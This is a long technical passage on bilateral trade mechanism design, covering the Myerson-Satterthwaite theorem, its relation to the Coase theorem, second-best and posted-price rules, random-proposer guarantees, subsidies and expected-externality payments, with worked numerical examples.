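The assumption that the intervals have no gaps is also essential. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, with all four combinations equally likely. The ranges overlap, but a fixed price of 2 is efficient because the only worthwhile trade is between a seller with a cost of 1 and a buyer with a value of 3. Both accept that price, while a seller with a cost of 4 or a buyer with a value of 0 refuses it.

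If $V = 4$, the buyer's cost is also either 1 or 4, and a high cost on either side makes the trade worthless. High-cost parties never trade, so a low-cost party gains nothing by reporting a high cost. The rule can therefore get honest reports from both parties without leaving either any information rent.

If a high-cost party should sometimes trade, the gains from trade may not cover the profits needed to keep both sides honest. In Myerson's example, $V = 100$ and each party's cost is equally likely to be 0 or 80, so an efficient rule has a high-cost party trade half the time. A party with no cost could claim a cost of 80 and expect a profit of at least 40, so it must expect at least that much from being honest. Half of all sellers and half of all buyers have no cost, so the required profits average at least 20 on each side, or 40 in total. But the expected gains are only 35, because the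 trade is worth 100 a quarter of the time and 20 half the time.

Efficiency becomes possible if the high cost is 70 instead of 80. The required profit falls to 35, while the expected gains rise to 40. One rule that works pays the seller 50 if both costs are low, 75 if only the seller's is high and 25 if only the buyer's is high. A low-cost seller expects 37.5 from an honest report, since it receives 50 half the time and 25 otherwise. If it claims a high cost, it receives 75 half the time and nothing otherwise, which also averages 37.5. The split rule would fail here because it would pay 85 instead of 75 to a seller who claimed a high cost.

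Manea and Maskin (2023), in *Withholding and damage in Bayesian trade mechanisms*, give another example in which efficiency is impossible. The seller's cost is equally likely to be 3 or some number $s_1$ between 0 and 1, and the buyer's value is equally likely to be 1 or 4. Every trade is worthwhile except the one between a seller with a cost of 3 and a buyer with a value of 1. Suppose $s_1$ is 0.5. The low-cost seller could imitate the high-cost one, who trades half the time, so it must expect at least $2.5/2 = 1.25$. The buyer with a value of 4 could likewise imitate the buyer with a value of 1, and must expect at least $3/2 = 1.5$. The totals for all these cases are:

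| Seller's cost | Buyer's value | Expected gains | Profit required | Efficient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 4 | 0 or 3 | 0.5 | 0 | possible |
| 0 or 70 | 30 or 100 | 40 | 35 | possible |
| 0 or 80 | 20 or 100 | 35 | 40 | impossible |
| 0.5 or 3 | 1 or 4 | 1.25 | 1.375 | impossible |

The shortfall in Manea and Maskin's example is $s_1/4$, which is only 0.125 when $s_1$ is 0.5. The best rule removes it by sometimes preventing the least valuable trade, between a seller with cost $s_1$ and a buyer with a value of 1. According to Manea and Maskin, this trade takes place with probability $2/(2 + s_1)$, or 80 percent when $s_1$ is 0.5. Making the trade less often also reduces what the buyer with a value of 4 could gain by claiming a value of 1.

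So when there are only a few possible costs, one has to compare the required profit with the gains to tell whether an efficient rule exists. Knowing that the ranges overlap isn't enough. Manea and Maskin credit Matsuo (1989) and Kos and Manea (2009) with working out which distributions of this kind allow efficiency. Gaps between possible costs matter because they limit the lies each party can tell. When costs can be only 0 or 70, a party with no cost can't claim a cost of 10, because everyone knows 10 is impossible. If costs could take any value in between, the rule would have to deter those lies too.

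### The Coase theorem

Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that, without transaction costs, people who can freely trade property rights will reach an efficient outcome no matter who owns the rights initially. This became known as the Coase theorem. According to Farrell's *Information and the Coase Theorem* (1987), some economists think the theorem has large implications for how much governments should intervene in the economy, while others consider it a mere tautology.

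The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem implies that two neighbours can miss worthwhile trades even if they can meet for free, need no lawyers and can rely on the courts to enforce any deal. If each has a private cost anywhere between 0 and 100, they will fail to make some of these trades however they bargain. Myerson counts the need to give people a reason to be honest as a source of transaction costs in Coase's sense. On this reading, Coase's claim remains true but doesn't apply to people with this sort of private information about their own costs.

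Whether every worthwhile trade can happen also depends on who owns the object at the start, as Myerson shows by reversing the roles in the 0-or-80 example. Suppose Ann values an object at 0 or 80 dollars and Ben values it at 20 or 100. If Ann owns it, this is the original example, in which no rule can make every worthwhile trade happen. If Ben owns it, the only worthwhile trade is when he values it at 20 and Ann values it at 80. A fixed price of 50 dollars makes that trade happen and no other, so the object always ends up with the person who values it more.

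Governments face this issue when they sell public assets. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences argues that it matters which company wins a radio licence, even if the winner can resell it, because the resale would itself be a trade between parties with private information. A company that values the licence more than its owner does may still fail to buy it, so a mistake in the original sale can persist.

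In the equilibria of the split rule, some worthwhile trades fail but no worthless ones happen, so owners keep things too often. *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* (2002) extends the point to goods that people can divide, such as land or an amount of pollution. For a broad class of preferences, the most efficient equilibrium of any bargaining rule leaves the parties too close to where they started. The property right therefore gives its owner a strategic advantage.

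Some laboratory evidence supports this difference between known and private values. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *An experimental study of the effect of private information*, compared two-person bargaining in the two situations. Outcomes were significantly less efficient and more biased when information was private. For that case, they rejected the Coase theorem's predictions in favour of a generalized version of the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem. They also found that bargaining often broke down.

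### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out only a single rule that makes all the worthwhile trades happen. It does not imply that most of them must fail. Any particular worthwhile trade will happen under a simple rule that fixes a price between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. For example, if the cost is 30 and the value is 60, a price of 45 works.

The theorem also doesn't determine how much the parties lose. In the earlier example, where $V = 100$ and each cost is spread evenly between 0 and 51, full efficiency is impossible. But both parties accept a fixed price of 50 about 96 percent of the time, which realizes 98 percent of the possible gains, and the best rule must do at least as well. When costs range up to 100, the best equilibrium of the split rule realizes 84 percent. McAfee argues that the proportion lost tends to be large when the possible gains are small.

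The required subsidy doesn't measure the loss either. In the example with a cost of 1 or 4 and a value of 0 or 3, the price of 2 was efficient without a subsidy. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that a positive density, however small, over the whole of both intervals makes efficiency impossible. Suppose one percent of sellers have costs spread evenly between 1 and 4, one percent of buyers have values spread evenly between 0 and 3, and the rest are as before.

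A price of 2 still realizes more than 99 percent of the possible gains. It misses only a few trades, such as one between a seller with a cost of 2.5 and a buyer with a value of 3. To include those trades, a rule would have to pay sellers with costs between 2 and 3 enough to take part. Sellers with a cost of 1 could then claim to have one of these higher costs, so the rule would have to leave the sellers with a cost of 1 a large rent. It would have to leave buyers with a value of 3 a large rent for the same reason. The smallest subsidy that would achieve full efficiency therefore jumps from zero to about 0.5 per pair, which is as much as all the trades are worth, even though the missed trades are worth less than 0.002 per pair.

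## The best any rule can do, and how much is lost

A voluntary rule without outside money has to leave out some worthwhile trades, but it can leave out the least valuable ones and keep the rest. Economists call the gains from making every worthwhile trade the first best, and the largest gains such a rule can achieve the second best. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed how to find the rule that achieves the second best.

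### Charging each trade for its information rent

Every trade a rule makes adds its net profit to the gains, but it also adds to the information rents of lower-cost parties. Suppose a party's cost has distribution $F$ and density $f$. If parties with a cost of $c$ trade a little more often, every party with a lower cost has to earn more, and there are $F(c)/f(c)$ of those for each party at $c$. This ratio is the information rent that an extra trade at that cost creates. Adding it to the cost gives the virtual cost:

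$$\psi(c) = c + \frac{F(c)}{f(c)}.$$

In the earlier example with two possible suppliers, the same adjustment turned a cost of 70 into a virtual cost of 120. The buyer's virtual value is its value minus the corresponding rent, or equivalently $V$ minus the buyer's virtual cost.

A pattern of trade is possible without a subsidy if a higher cost never raises a party's chance of trading and if $V - \psi_S(c_S) - \psi_B(c_B)$, added up over all the trades, is at least zero. With costs spread evenly between 0 and 100, $F(c)/f(c)$ is $c$, so the virtual cost is twice the cost. A trade between parties with costs of 10 and 20 has a net profit of 70 and creates rents of 30, which leaves 40 over. A trade between parties with costs of 30 and 40 has a net profit of 30 and creates rents of 70, so it falls 40 short. The two pairs are equally likely, so the surplus from the first can cover the shortfall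 from the second.

The best rule makes every trade that pays for itself and spends the surplus on trades that don't, starting with those that offer the most net profit for each unit of rent. It therefore makes a trade when

$$V - c_S - c_B \ge \alpha\left(\frac{F_S(c_S)}{f_S(c_S)} + \frac{F_B(c_B)}{f_B(c_B)}\right),$$

where $F_S$ and $F_B$ here both describe costs. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the efficient rule, which runs a deficit. Setting $\alpha = 1$ allows only trades that pay for themselves and leaves a surplus. The best $\alpha$ lies in between, where the surplus is used up exactly.

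For uniform priors with $V = 1$, let $s$ be the sum of the two costs. The rents also add up to $s$, so the rule makes every trade for which $s$ is below some limit $k$. Each trade leaves $1 - 2s$ over, and the density of $s$ is $s$, so the budget balances when

$$\int_0^k (1 - 2s)\,s\,ds = \frac{k^2}{2} - \frac{2k^3}{3} = 0.$$

This gives $k = 3/4$. The best rule makes every trade with a net profit of at least 1/4, and $\alpha$ is 1/3.

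Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that a suitable $\alpha$ exists whenever virtual costs rise with true costs on both sides. This condition fails for some priors, for instance those in which a cluster of parties has nearly the same cost. The formula could then give a higher-cost party more trades than a lower-cost one, and a rule that does this cannot induce honest reporting. Myerson's auction methods handle these cases.

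### Where the even split matches the best rule

Under uniform priors, the linear equilibrium of the even split makes exactly the trades worth at least 1/4, so it achieves 84.4 percent of the first best, the most any rule can achieve.

This isn't limited to uniform priors. Suppose both costs have the distribution $F(c) = c^a$ on the interval from 0 to 1, where a larger $a$ makes high costs more likely. The split rule then has a linear equilibrium in which each party reports

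$$r(c) = \frac{2a\,c}{2a+1} + \frac{1}{2a+2},$$

and trade happens when the net profit is at least $1/(2a+2)$. The best rule has the same threshold.

The split rule and the best rule generally make different trades unless the buyer's and seller's costs have the same distribution, in which case they may make the same ones. In an equilibrium of the split rule, how much the seller overstates depends on the distribution of the buyer's cost. The best rule instead adjusts the seller's cost for a rent that depends on the distribution of the seller's own cost.

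For example, suppose the seller's cost is spread evenly between 0 and 100, while the buyer's cost is the higher of two such draws. With $V = 100$, the two rules make these trades:

$$\text{best rule: } 1.37\,c_S + 1.18\,c_B \le 100, \qquad \text{linear equilibrium: } 1.40\,c_S + 1.17\,c_B \le 100.$$

Unlike the linear equilibrium, the best rule allows a seller with a cost of 70 to trade with a buyer with a cost of 3. But total gains are nearly the same under both, at about 82.5 percent of the first best.

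The best rule can achieve a larger share of the first best when only a few costs are possible. In Myerson's 0-or-80 example, it always makes the trade between two low-cost parties, and makes it with probability 5/6 when one party has a low cost and the other a high cost. The rule achieves 95 percent of the first best, compared with 86 and 57 percent in the two equilibria of the split rule described earlier.

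### A broker who keeps the difference

Suppose the parties can trade only through a broker, who keeps the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the broker earns the most when $\alpha = 1$, because the broker loses money on every trade that doesn't cover its own rents. Under uniform priors, the broker therefore arranges only trades with a net profit of at least $V/2$.

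The broker pays the seller the highest cost the seller could have reported and still traded, and charges the buyer the lowest value the buyer could have reported and still traded. With $V = 100$ and costs of 10 on each side, the seller receives 40, the buyer pays 60 and the broker keeps 20. Parties with costs of 30 and 40 don't trade.

| Rule, with uniform costs and $V = 100$ | $\alpha$ | Smallest net profit that trades | Chance of trade | Share of first best | Money left over per pair |
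|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient rule | 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% | −16.7 |
| Best balanced rule | 1/3 | 25 | 28% | 84% | 0 |
| Broker's rule | 1 | 50 | 12.5% | 50% | 4.2 |

The broker takes half of the gains that remain, which leaves each trader with an average of 2.1 instead of the 7.0 from the even split. Bei, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *The Power of Simple Mechanisms*, cite a result that under other priors a profit-maximizing broker can leave almost none of the first-best gains.

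### The worst case is one half

Uniform priors are only one case, and for decades nobody knew how bad the second best could be. Some priors that give a fairly low figure are easy to analyse. Let $V = 100$, and let the chance that a party's cost is at most $c$ be $e^{c - 100}$, so that most costs are close to 100. Then $F(c)/f(c)$ is 1 for every positive cost, and each trade creates rents of about 2 in total. The net profits of worthwhile trades are close to exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, which is half of what is needed to cover the rents. Dropping every trade worth less than 1 raises the mean to 2. A fraction $1/e$ of worthwhile trades remains, worth twice as much on average as before, so the second best is about $2/e$ of the first best, or 74 percent.

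According to Liu and colleagues, the worst case was known to lie between 0.317 and this same 0.736. In June 2026 they showed that it is exactly one half. For any independent priors with finite expected gains, some voluntary, self-financing rule achieves at least half of the first best, and for some priors no such rule does appreciably better.

The proof first replaces the continuous priors with a finite grid of possible costs and values. It then drops the budget constraint and instead scores each pattern of trade by its gains plus $\lambda$ times its surplus, counting a deficit as negative surplus. By a standard duality result, it is enough to find, for every $\lambda$, a pattern that scores at least half of the first best, even if it runs a deficit.

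Liu and colleagues look for a pattern of trades that works for any distribution of the buyer's value. That leaves one inequality to satisfy for each possible buyer value. They go through these values from lowest to highest. At each one, they copy the trades allowed at the previous value and add trades with the lowest-cost sellers until the inequality holds.

In one of their examples, the seller's cost is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, and $\lambda$ is 1. The procedure begins like this:

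| Buyer's value | Chance of trade with a seller whose cost is 0 | Chance of trade with a seller whose cost is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 56% | 0% |
| 3 | 97% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 34% |

Every trade at a low value creates rents for buyers with higher values, which makes the later inequalities harder to satisfy, so the procedure might reach a point where no further trade helps. Liu and colleagues rule this out by contradiction. They suppose the procedure fails, take the shortest list of seller probabilities for which it does, and show that removing one entry leaves a shorter list that also fails.

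The figure of one half comes from the hardest case in this argument, where the probability of trade that the procedure requires is the target share times a number that is always below 2 but can be arbitrarily close to it. One half is therefore the highest target that never requires a probability above 1.

### Priors that lose half the gains

To show that no higher guarantee is possible, Liu and colleagues constructed priors that treat the two sides alike. With $V = 1$, the chance that either party's cost is at most $y$ is

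$$F(y) = \left(\frac{m\,\varepsilon}{m\,\varepsilon + (1+m)(1-y)}\right)^{m/(1+m)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is small. Most costs are then close to 1, but each party has a small chance of having no cost at all.

No one has a lower cost than a party with no cost, so no lower-cost party can imitate it, and trading with it creates no rent on its side. When two such parties trade, the whole net profit of 1 is left over. Every other trade runs a deficit, and the best rule uses the surplus to cover trades in which one party has no cost and the other's cost is not too high. It allows no trades between two parties with positive costs, even though many of those would be worthwhile.

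As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the second best approaches 64 percent of the first best if $m = 1$, 54 percent if $m = 3$ and 51 percent if $m = 9$. This limiting share approaches one half as $m$ grows. If $m$ instead grows without limit before $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the share approaches 100 percent.

Priors this extreme are a poor guide to ordinary trades. Liu and colleagues mention a follow-up that raises the guarantee to 72.5 percent when the buyer's value has a monotone hazard rate, meaning that as the price rises, buyers still willing to pay become no less likely to drop out at the next small increase. Uniform and exponential distributions satisfy this condition.

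### Posted prices

The best rule depends on the priors and makes honesty best only on average. A designer might prefer a rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy. If that rule must also be voluntary and balance the budget for every pair of reports, it must in effect be a posted price that each side accepts or refuses.

To see why, suppose a rule uses no randomness. If a seller could change the price by reporting a different cost and still trade, some seller would misreport to get a better price. So every seller who trades with a given buyer must receive the same price, and likewise every buyer who trades with a given seller must pay the same price. Now suppose the rule lets a seller with a cost of 30 trade with a buyer whose value is 60, and a seller with a cost of 20 trade with a buyer whose value is 50. It must also let the seller with a cost of 20 trade with the buyer whose value is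 60. That trade shares a buyer with the first and a seller with the second, so all three have the same price.

Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson published the result in 1987 under some technical conditions. Čopič and Ponsatí (2016), in *Optimal robust bilateral trade*, proved it in general, including for rules that randomize. In their example, the price is halfway between the reported cost and the reported value, just as under the split rule, but the trade happens only with a probability equal to the reported net profit. With $V = 100$, parties with a cost of 30 and a value of 60 trade at 45, but only 30 percent of the time. A seller who reports $r$ to a buyer with value $v$ then expects a profit proportional to

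$$(v - r)\left(\frac{r + v}{2} - c_S\right),$$

which is highest at $r = c_S$. An overstatement improves the price but lowers the chance of trade by just enough to make it unprofitable. Each party's expected profit is the same as if someone had drawn a price at random between 0 and 100 and asked both parties whether they accepted it.

Under uniform priors this random price achieves only half of the first best. A fixed price can do better. To calculate the gains from a price $p$, let $F_B$ describe the buyer's value again, as in the proof of the theorem. A trade at $p$ requires a cost below $p$ and a value above it, and its net profit is the distance from the cost up to $p$ plus the distance from $p$ up to the value. The expected gains are therefore

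$$F_S(p)\int_p^{\infty}\bigl(1 - F_B(t)\bigr)dt + \bigl(1 - F_B(p)\bigr)\int_0^p F_S(t)\,dt.$$

With $V = 1$ and uniform priors, the expected gains at price $p$ are $p(1-p)/2$. They are largest at $p = 1/2$, where they equal 1/8. This is 75 percent of the first best, the same share as in the single-price equilibrium of the split rule.

McAfee proved that a fixed price $p$ achieves a share of the first best at least as large as the smaller of $F_S(p)$ and $1 - F_B(p)$. If the buyer's median value is higher than the seller's median cost, any price between the two medians therefore achieves at least half of the first best. McAfee also compared fixed prices with the best rule when the cost and the value are exponentially distributed. If the two have the same mean, the best fixed price achieves 74 percent of the first best, which is 86 percent of what the best rule achieves. As the seller's average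 cost rises far above the buyer's average value, the best fixed price falls toward 59 percent of the first best and the best rule toward 80 percent.

Without a condition on the medians, a fixed price can lose almost all the gains from trade. Under the earlier priors where costs cluster near 100, the best rule achieves about 74 percent of the first best, and no fixed price achieves more than 2 percent. Worthwhile trades under these priors are spread across the whole range of prices, and most are worth only about 1, so any one price works for very few of them. These trades are also extremely rare, so the parties lose a large share of very small expected gains.

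### Burning money

One alternative to posted prices is to charge the buyer more than the seller receives and throw away the difference. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* examines whether this could ever leave the traders better off.

If honesty only has to be best on average, burning money doesn't help when the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent. The rule could return the expected waste to the traders without changing which trades happen. Burning money also doesn't help when honesty must be a dominant strategy and the rule doesn't randomize. Suppose such a rule allows trade when the cost is 10 and the value is 20, and also when the cost is 80 and the value is 90. It must then allow trade when the cost is 10 and the value is 90. In that trade, the buyer could claim a value of 20, so it would pay at most 20. The seller could claim a cost of 80, so it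 would receive at least 80. The rule would need at least 60 from outside, so there would be no money to burn.

A rule can avoid this deficit by randomizing, so that each of the first two trades happens only some of the time, which reduces what the parties could gain by lying. The November 2026 paper proves that, for some independent priors, such a rule can make both traders better off than any posted price by an arbitrarily large factor, even after subtracting the burned money. But it also proves that these rules, like other dominant-strategy rules, can't guarantee any fixed share of the first best.

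### Letting a coin toss choose who names the price

Another simple procedure is to toss a coin to decide which party makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. With uniform priors, this achieves 75 percent of the first best, the same as when one side always names the price. Hartline and Wang (2025), in *A Geometric Analysis of Gains from Trade*, point out that whoever runs the procedure doesn't need to know the priors. The proposer still needs to know them, because the best offer depends on how likely the other party is to accept.

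Unlike posted prices, a random proposer guarantees a fixed share of the first best. Hartline and Wang give a short proof that this share is at least a quarter. Take a buyer with value $v$, and suppose a fraction $x$ of all sellers have costs below $v$. Let $b$ be the median cost among those sellers. They divide the potential gains from this buyer's trades into the part at prices above $b$ and the part at prices below it.

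The part above $b$ is at most $(v - b)x$. A buyer who offers $b$ earns $(v - b)x/2$ on average, which is at least half of this part. If all sellers are ranked from lowest cost to highest, a seller who asks for the cost of the seller twice as far up the ranking earns, on average, at least half of the part below $b$. The best offers earn at least as much as these, and each party makes the offer half the time, so the procedure yields at least a quarter of the total.

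Better proofs have since raised this guarantee, while specially constructed priors have lowered the ceiling:

| Result for a random proposer | Share of the first best |
|---|---|
| First guarantee, 2022 | at least 0.121 |
| Improved guarantee, 2022 | at least 0.318 |
| $1/\pi$, July 2026 | at least 0.3183 |
| $1/e$, September 2026 | at least 0.368 |
| First explicit example, 2021 | at most 0.495 |
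| Example from an AI-guided search, 2026 | at most 0.482 |
| Explicit family, July 2026 | at most 0.460 |
| Nested priors, October 2026 | at most 0.437 |

The procedure always achieves at least half of the second best, but it can achieve slightly less than half of the first best. Babaioff, Dobzinski and Kupfer (2021) gave an example of this in *A Note on the Gains from Trade of the Random-Offerer Mechanism*, refuting the natural conjecture that the procedure guarantees half of both.

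*Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* obtained $1/\pi$ by adapting the method that Liu and colleagues used for the one-half result. The sum of gains from trade and budget surplus, weighted equally, splits into two parts. One is at most the profit of a seller who makes the offer, and the other is at most the profit of a buyer who does.

Bei and colleagues proved the $1/e$ guarantee differently. They rank buyers from the highest value and sellers from the lowest cost, then shrink the set of worthwhile trades by a random factor on each side. The two factors always multiply to $1/e$. The edges of the smaller set correspond to prices that a seller or a buyer could offer, and a weighted average of the profits from those prices is exactly $1/e$ of the first best. Proposers who choose their best offers do at least as well. The same guarantee holds in markets with many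 buyers and sellers, where they show that it can't be improved.

For one buyer and one seller, the exact figure is still unknown. Shang and Chen (2026) found the lowest upper bound so far in *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*. They started with a seller distribution that includes a group with the lowest possible cost, then replaced that group with a shrunken copy of a similar distribution. Each repetition of this step adds losses at a smaller scale, and the share achieved approaches 0.4369.

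### Shares of the gains and shares of total welfare

Some results in this literature look much more favourable because they are stated in terms of total welfare instead of the gains from trade. Total welfare is the value of the item to whoever ends up with it, so it counts the seller's value when there is no trade. If an item is worth 1,030 to its owner and 1,060 to a buyer, failing to trade loses the entire gain of 30 but preserves 97 percent of total welfare.

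The difference between the share of welfare and the share of gains achieved is large in the uniform example too. With $V = 100$, the first best yields an average welfare of 66.7, and never trading yields 50, or 75 percent of that. A fixed price of 50 achieves 94 percent of first-best welfare but 75 percent of the gains from trade. The best balanced rule achieves 96 percent of the welfare and 84 percent of the gains.

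A fixed price can therefore guarantee a substantial share of welfare even though it guarantees no share of the gains. *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (2026) shows that the best fixed price always secures at least 0.738 of first-best welfare, and that no fixed price can guarantee more. Tao Jiang, Minbo Gao and Shaowei Cai independently found the same number. In *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade*, Dobzinski and Shaulker (2026) raise the guarantee to 0.746 by letting the buyer make an offer at or above a set minimum.

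| Rule | Measure | Share guaranteed for all independent priors |
|---|---|---|
| Best balanced rule | gains from trade | exactly 1/2 |
| Random proposer | gains from trade | between 0.368 and 0.437 |
| Best posted price | gains from trade | none |
| Best posted price | total welfare | exactly 0.738 |
| Buyer's offer with a minimum price | total welfare | at least 0.746 |

The appropriate measure depends on what the seller's cost represents. If the seller already owns the item and enjoys using it, total welfare makes sense. If the seller would have to produce the item, $c_S$ is an expense avoided when there is no trade, so the gains from trade better measure what the parties have lost.

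### Whether anyone could enforce the best rule

The second best requires a rule that sets the price according to a cost nobody can check. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) object in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* that in practice the seller usually runs the sale, and that no contract can hold the seller to such a rule.

Their example involves two goods. The seller has one of two cost types, A or B, and the buyer is equally likely to be any of three types. Under the rule that earns the seller the most, a buyer of the first type pays 822 dollars for both goods if the seller is type A and 774 dollars if the seller is type B. Once the buyer has revealed its type, a seller of either type would claim to be type A and charge 822 dollars. Expecting this, the buyer would no longer report its type honestly.

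The seller expects to earn 342 dollars under that rule and 335 dollars by posting its own best prices. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser propose a more realistic procedure in which the seller asks which good the buyer values more and then posts prices. The seller expects to earn 339 dollars this way. But they prove that when only one good is for sale, this kind of talk can't make either party better off than posting a price would.

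The objection depends on who reports first. If a type-B seller had to commit to a report before hearing from the buyer, claiming to be type A would gain 48 dollars from the first type of buyer but lose 180 dollars from the second, because the rule would then sell that buyer only one good instead of two. The seller would therefore be honest. When both parties submit sealed offers at the same time, as in the even split, neither hears the other's report first, and no one has to verify a cost. A seller who hears the buyer's report first can name a price, and the gains then fall to those of a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

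## Remedies and the condition each one gives up

Even the best voluntary, self-financing rule loses some worthwhile trades, so saving all of them means giving up one of the theorem's conditions. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* sorts the usual remedies by what they give up. An outside subsidy gives up budget balance, compulsory participation gives up the right to refuse, and some rules for larger markets give up a little efficiency. Other remedies change the situation itself, for example by dividing ownership of the item or checking the parties' costs.

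### Outside money

If someone else covers the deficit, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments make honesty a dominant strategy and every worthwhile trade happens. Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla (2026), in *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade*, suggest that a regulated marketplace, a procurement platform, a public agency or a clearinghouse might pay. With $V = 100$ and uniform costs, the average bill is 16.7 per pair. But the deficit equals the reported net profit, so a single pair can cost the payer as much as 100. Few institutions can promise to pay an amount that depends on what the parties report.

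Le and colleagues show how to limit the largest deficit without changing the average deficit. In the uniform example, each party pays an extra charge equal to the amount by which the other party's reported cost falls below 50, and gets back a fixed 12.5, the charge's average. Neither adjustment depends on a party's own report, so honesty remains a dominant strategy.

| Seller's cost | Buyer's cost | Trade | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Deficit | Deficit without the charges |
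|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 37.5 | 62.5 | 25 | 100 |
| 30 | 40 | yes | 37.5 | 62.5 | 25 | 30 |
| 10 | 60 | yes | 37.5 | 52.5 | 15 | 30 |
| 10 | 95 | no | 27.5 | 12.5 | −15 | 0 |
| 80 | 80 | no | −12.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 0 |

The deficit never exceeds 25, but the parties have to risk an occasional loss. The buyer with a cost of 95 pays 27.5 and gets nothing, although no party loses on average.

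No efficient rule can lower the ceiling below 25 if honesty is a dominant strategy and participation is voluntary. Any such rule makes the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments and charges each party an amount that depends only on the other party's report. Those charges can't average more than zero, or parties with a cost of 100 would stay away. Among pairs whose two costs are equal, the deficits without charges average 25 over all possible costs, and the charges can't lower that average. At least one of these pairs must therefore have a deficit of 25 or more. Le and colleagues prove a general version, in which the lowest possible ceiling equals the gains per pair in a very large market with the same distributions of costs.

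How much the outsider has to risk depends on how much protection the parties want:

| Honesty is best | Protection for honest parties | Average subsidy | Largest subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| whatever the other reports | never lose | 16.7 | 100 |
| whatever the other reports | never expect to lose | 16.7 | 25 |
| on average | never expect to lose | 16.7 | 16.7 |

A ceiling also limits what the parties can gain by colluding. Without one, any two parties could collect 100 by both claiming a cost of zero. With the ceiling, parties with costs of 30 and 40 can't get more from the outsider than the 25 they receive by being honest. Other pairs can still gain. For example, parties with costs of 10 and 95 would pay the outsider 15 if honest, but could collect 25 if the seller claimed a cost of 60.

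Two people with nothing to trade could also sign up, claim high costs and share 25. *Optimality versus Practicality in Market Design* (Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis, 2013) points out that any rule that lets people profit without trading may attract fraudulent sellers with no item and fraudulent buyers with no money.

Ruling out collusion altogether leads back to posted prices. In *Multidimensional bargaining and posted prices*, Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021) study rules that don't randomize, make honesty a dominant strategy and never impose a loss. They show that any such rule that also balances the budget must be a posted price, even when the parties bargain over several goods. They obtain a similar result when they replace budget balance with resistance to collusion and a "no free lunch" condition.

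### Agreement before costs are known

The parties can provide the missing money themselves if they commit to a rule before learning their costs. The rule d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet published in 1979 pays each party the benefit its report is expected to bring the other, known as the expected externality. *Paying the Expected Externality for a Price Quote Achieves Bargaining Efficiency* (Chatterjee, Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1978) drew on a 1975 discussion paper by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet and applied the idea to a single buyer and seller. One of its schemes adds such payments to a price between the two offers, which amounts to repairing the split rule when that price is the midpoint.

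To derive the payments, let $V = 1$ and let both costs be uniform. Under the split rule, a seller who reports $r$ leaves an honest buyer with an expected profit of

$$e(r) = \int_0^{1-r}\frac{1 - r - y}{2}\,dy = \frac{(1-r)^2}{4}.$$

A higher report reduces this profit, but the seller ignores that loss because it falls on the buyer. Suppose the buyer now pays the seller $e(r_S)$ whether or not they trade. A seller with cost $c$ then expects its own profit from the split plus an amount equal to the buyer's, which together make up the whole net profit of the trades that its report allows:

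$$\int_0^{1-r}(1 - c - y)\,dy.$$

Here $1 - c - y$ is positive for every worthwhile trade and negative for every other. The seller therefore wants its report to allow all the worthwhile trades and no others, which means reporting $r = c$. The seller also pays the buyer $e(r_B)$, which gives the buyer the same incentive. That payment depends only on the buyer's report, so it doesn't affect what the seller wants to report. For other priors, the payment for a report of $r$ is

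$$e(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^{V-r}F(y)\,dy,$$

where $F$ is the distribution of the other party's cost.

With $V = 100$, a seller's cost of 30 and a buyer's cost of 40, the seller receives 12.25 for its report and the buyer receives 9. The usual payment is 45, so the buyer pays $45 + 12.25 - 9 = 48.25$ in total. If the seller reported 53.3, its best lie under the split rule, its expected profit from the split would rise from 12.25 to 16.3. But the payment for its report would fall from 12.25 to 5.4, so it would lose 2.7 overall.

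The split rule gave honest parties only half of the profit they needed, and these payments supply the other half without outside money. But each party must also pay for the other's report, and this payment averages 1/12. A party with a cost of 1 never trades and earns nothing for its own report, so it expects to lose 1/12 and would refuse to take part if it could. A fixed side payment can shift this loss from one party to the other, but the expected losses of the highest-cost seller and the highest-cost buyer always total 1/6.

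Before learning its cost, each party expects to gain 1/12, so both would sign a binding contract then. Someone with authority over both parties could also impose the rule, as a head office could on two divisions of a company. Chatterjee and colleagues allow for this and mention a wage negotiation in which a price stabilization board might know the relevant distributions.

In another of their schemes, the seller quotes a price that the buyer can accept or refuse. Either way, the buyer pays the seller the benefit that the buyer would expect from that quote on average. With $V = 100$ and uniform costs, a seller with a cost of 30 who quotes 30 receives 24.5 for the quote and makes no profit on the sale. If it quoted 65, as it would without the payment, it would earn less in total, an average of 12.25 from the sale plus 6.1 for the quote. In the note's example, the seller's cost is uniform between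 0 and 2 and the buyer's value is uniform between 1 and 3. The payments raise the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 7/8. Without them, the parties realize only 78 percent of the possible gains.

These payments depend on the priors, so a mistaken prior can make honesty unprofitable. Parties who agree early can also use a rule under which honesty is a dominant strategy. In the uniform example, each party could pay a fee of 12.5 in advance to join the rule with the ceiling of 25. The fees cover the largest possible deficit, and both parties would still join because each expects to earn 16.7 from the rule. Whoever runs the rule then keeps an average of 8.3 per pair, half of the gains from trade. Le and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind can avoid every deficit exactly when twice the expected gains are at least the gains per pair in a very large market. This condition holds whenever the buyer's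 average value is at least the seller's average cost.

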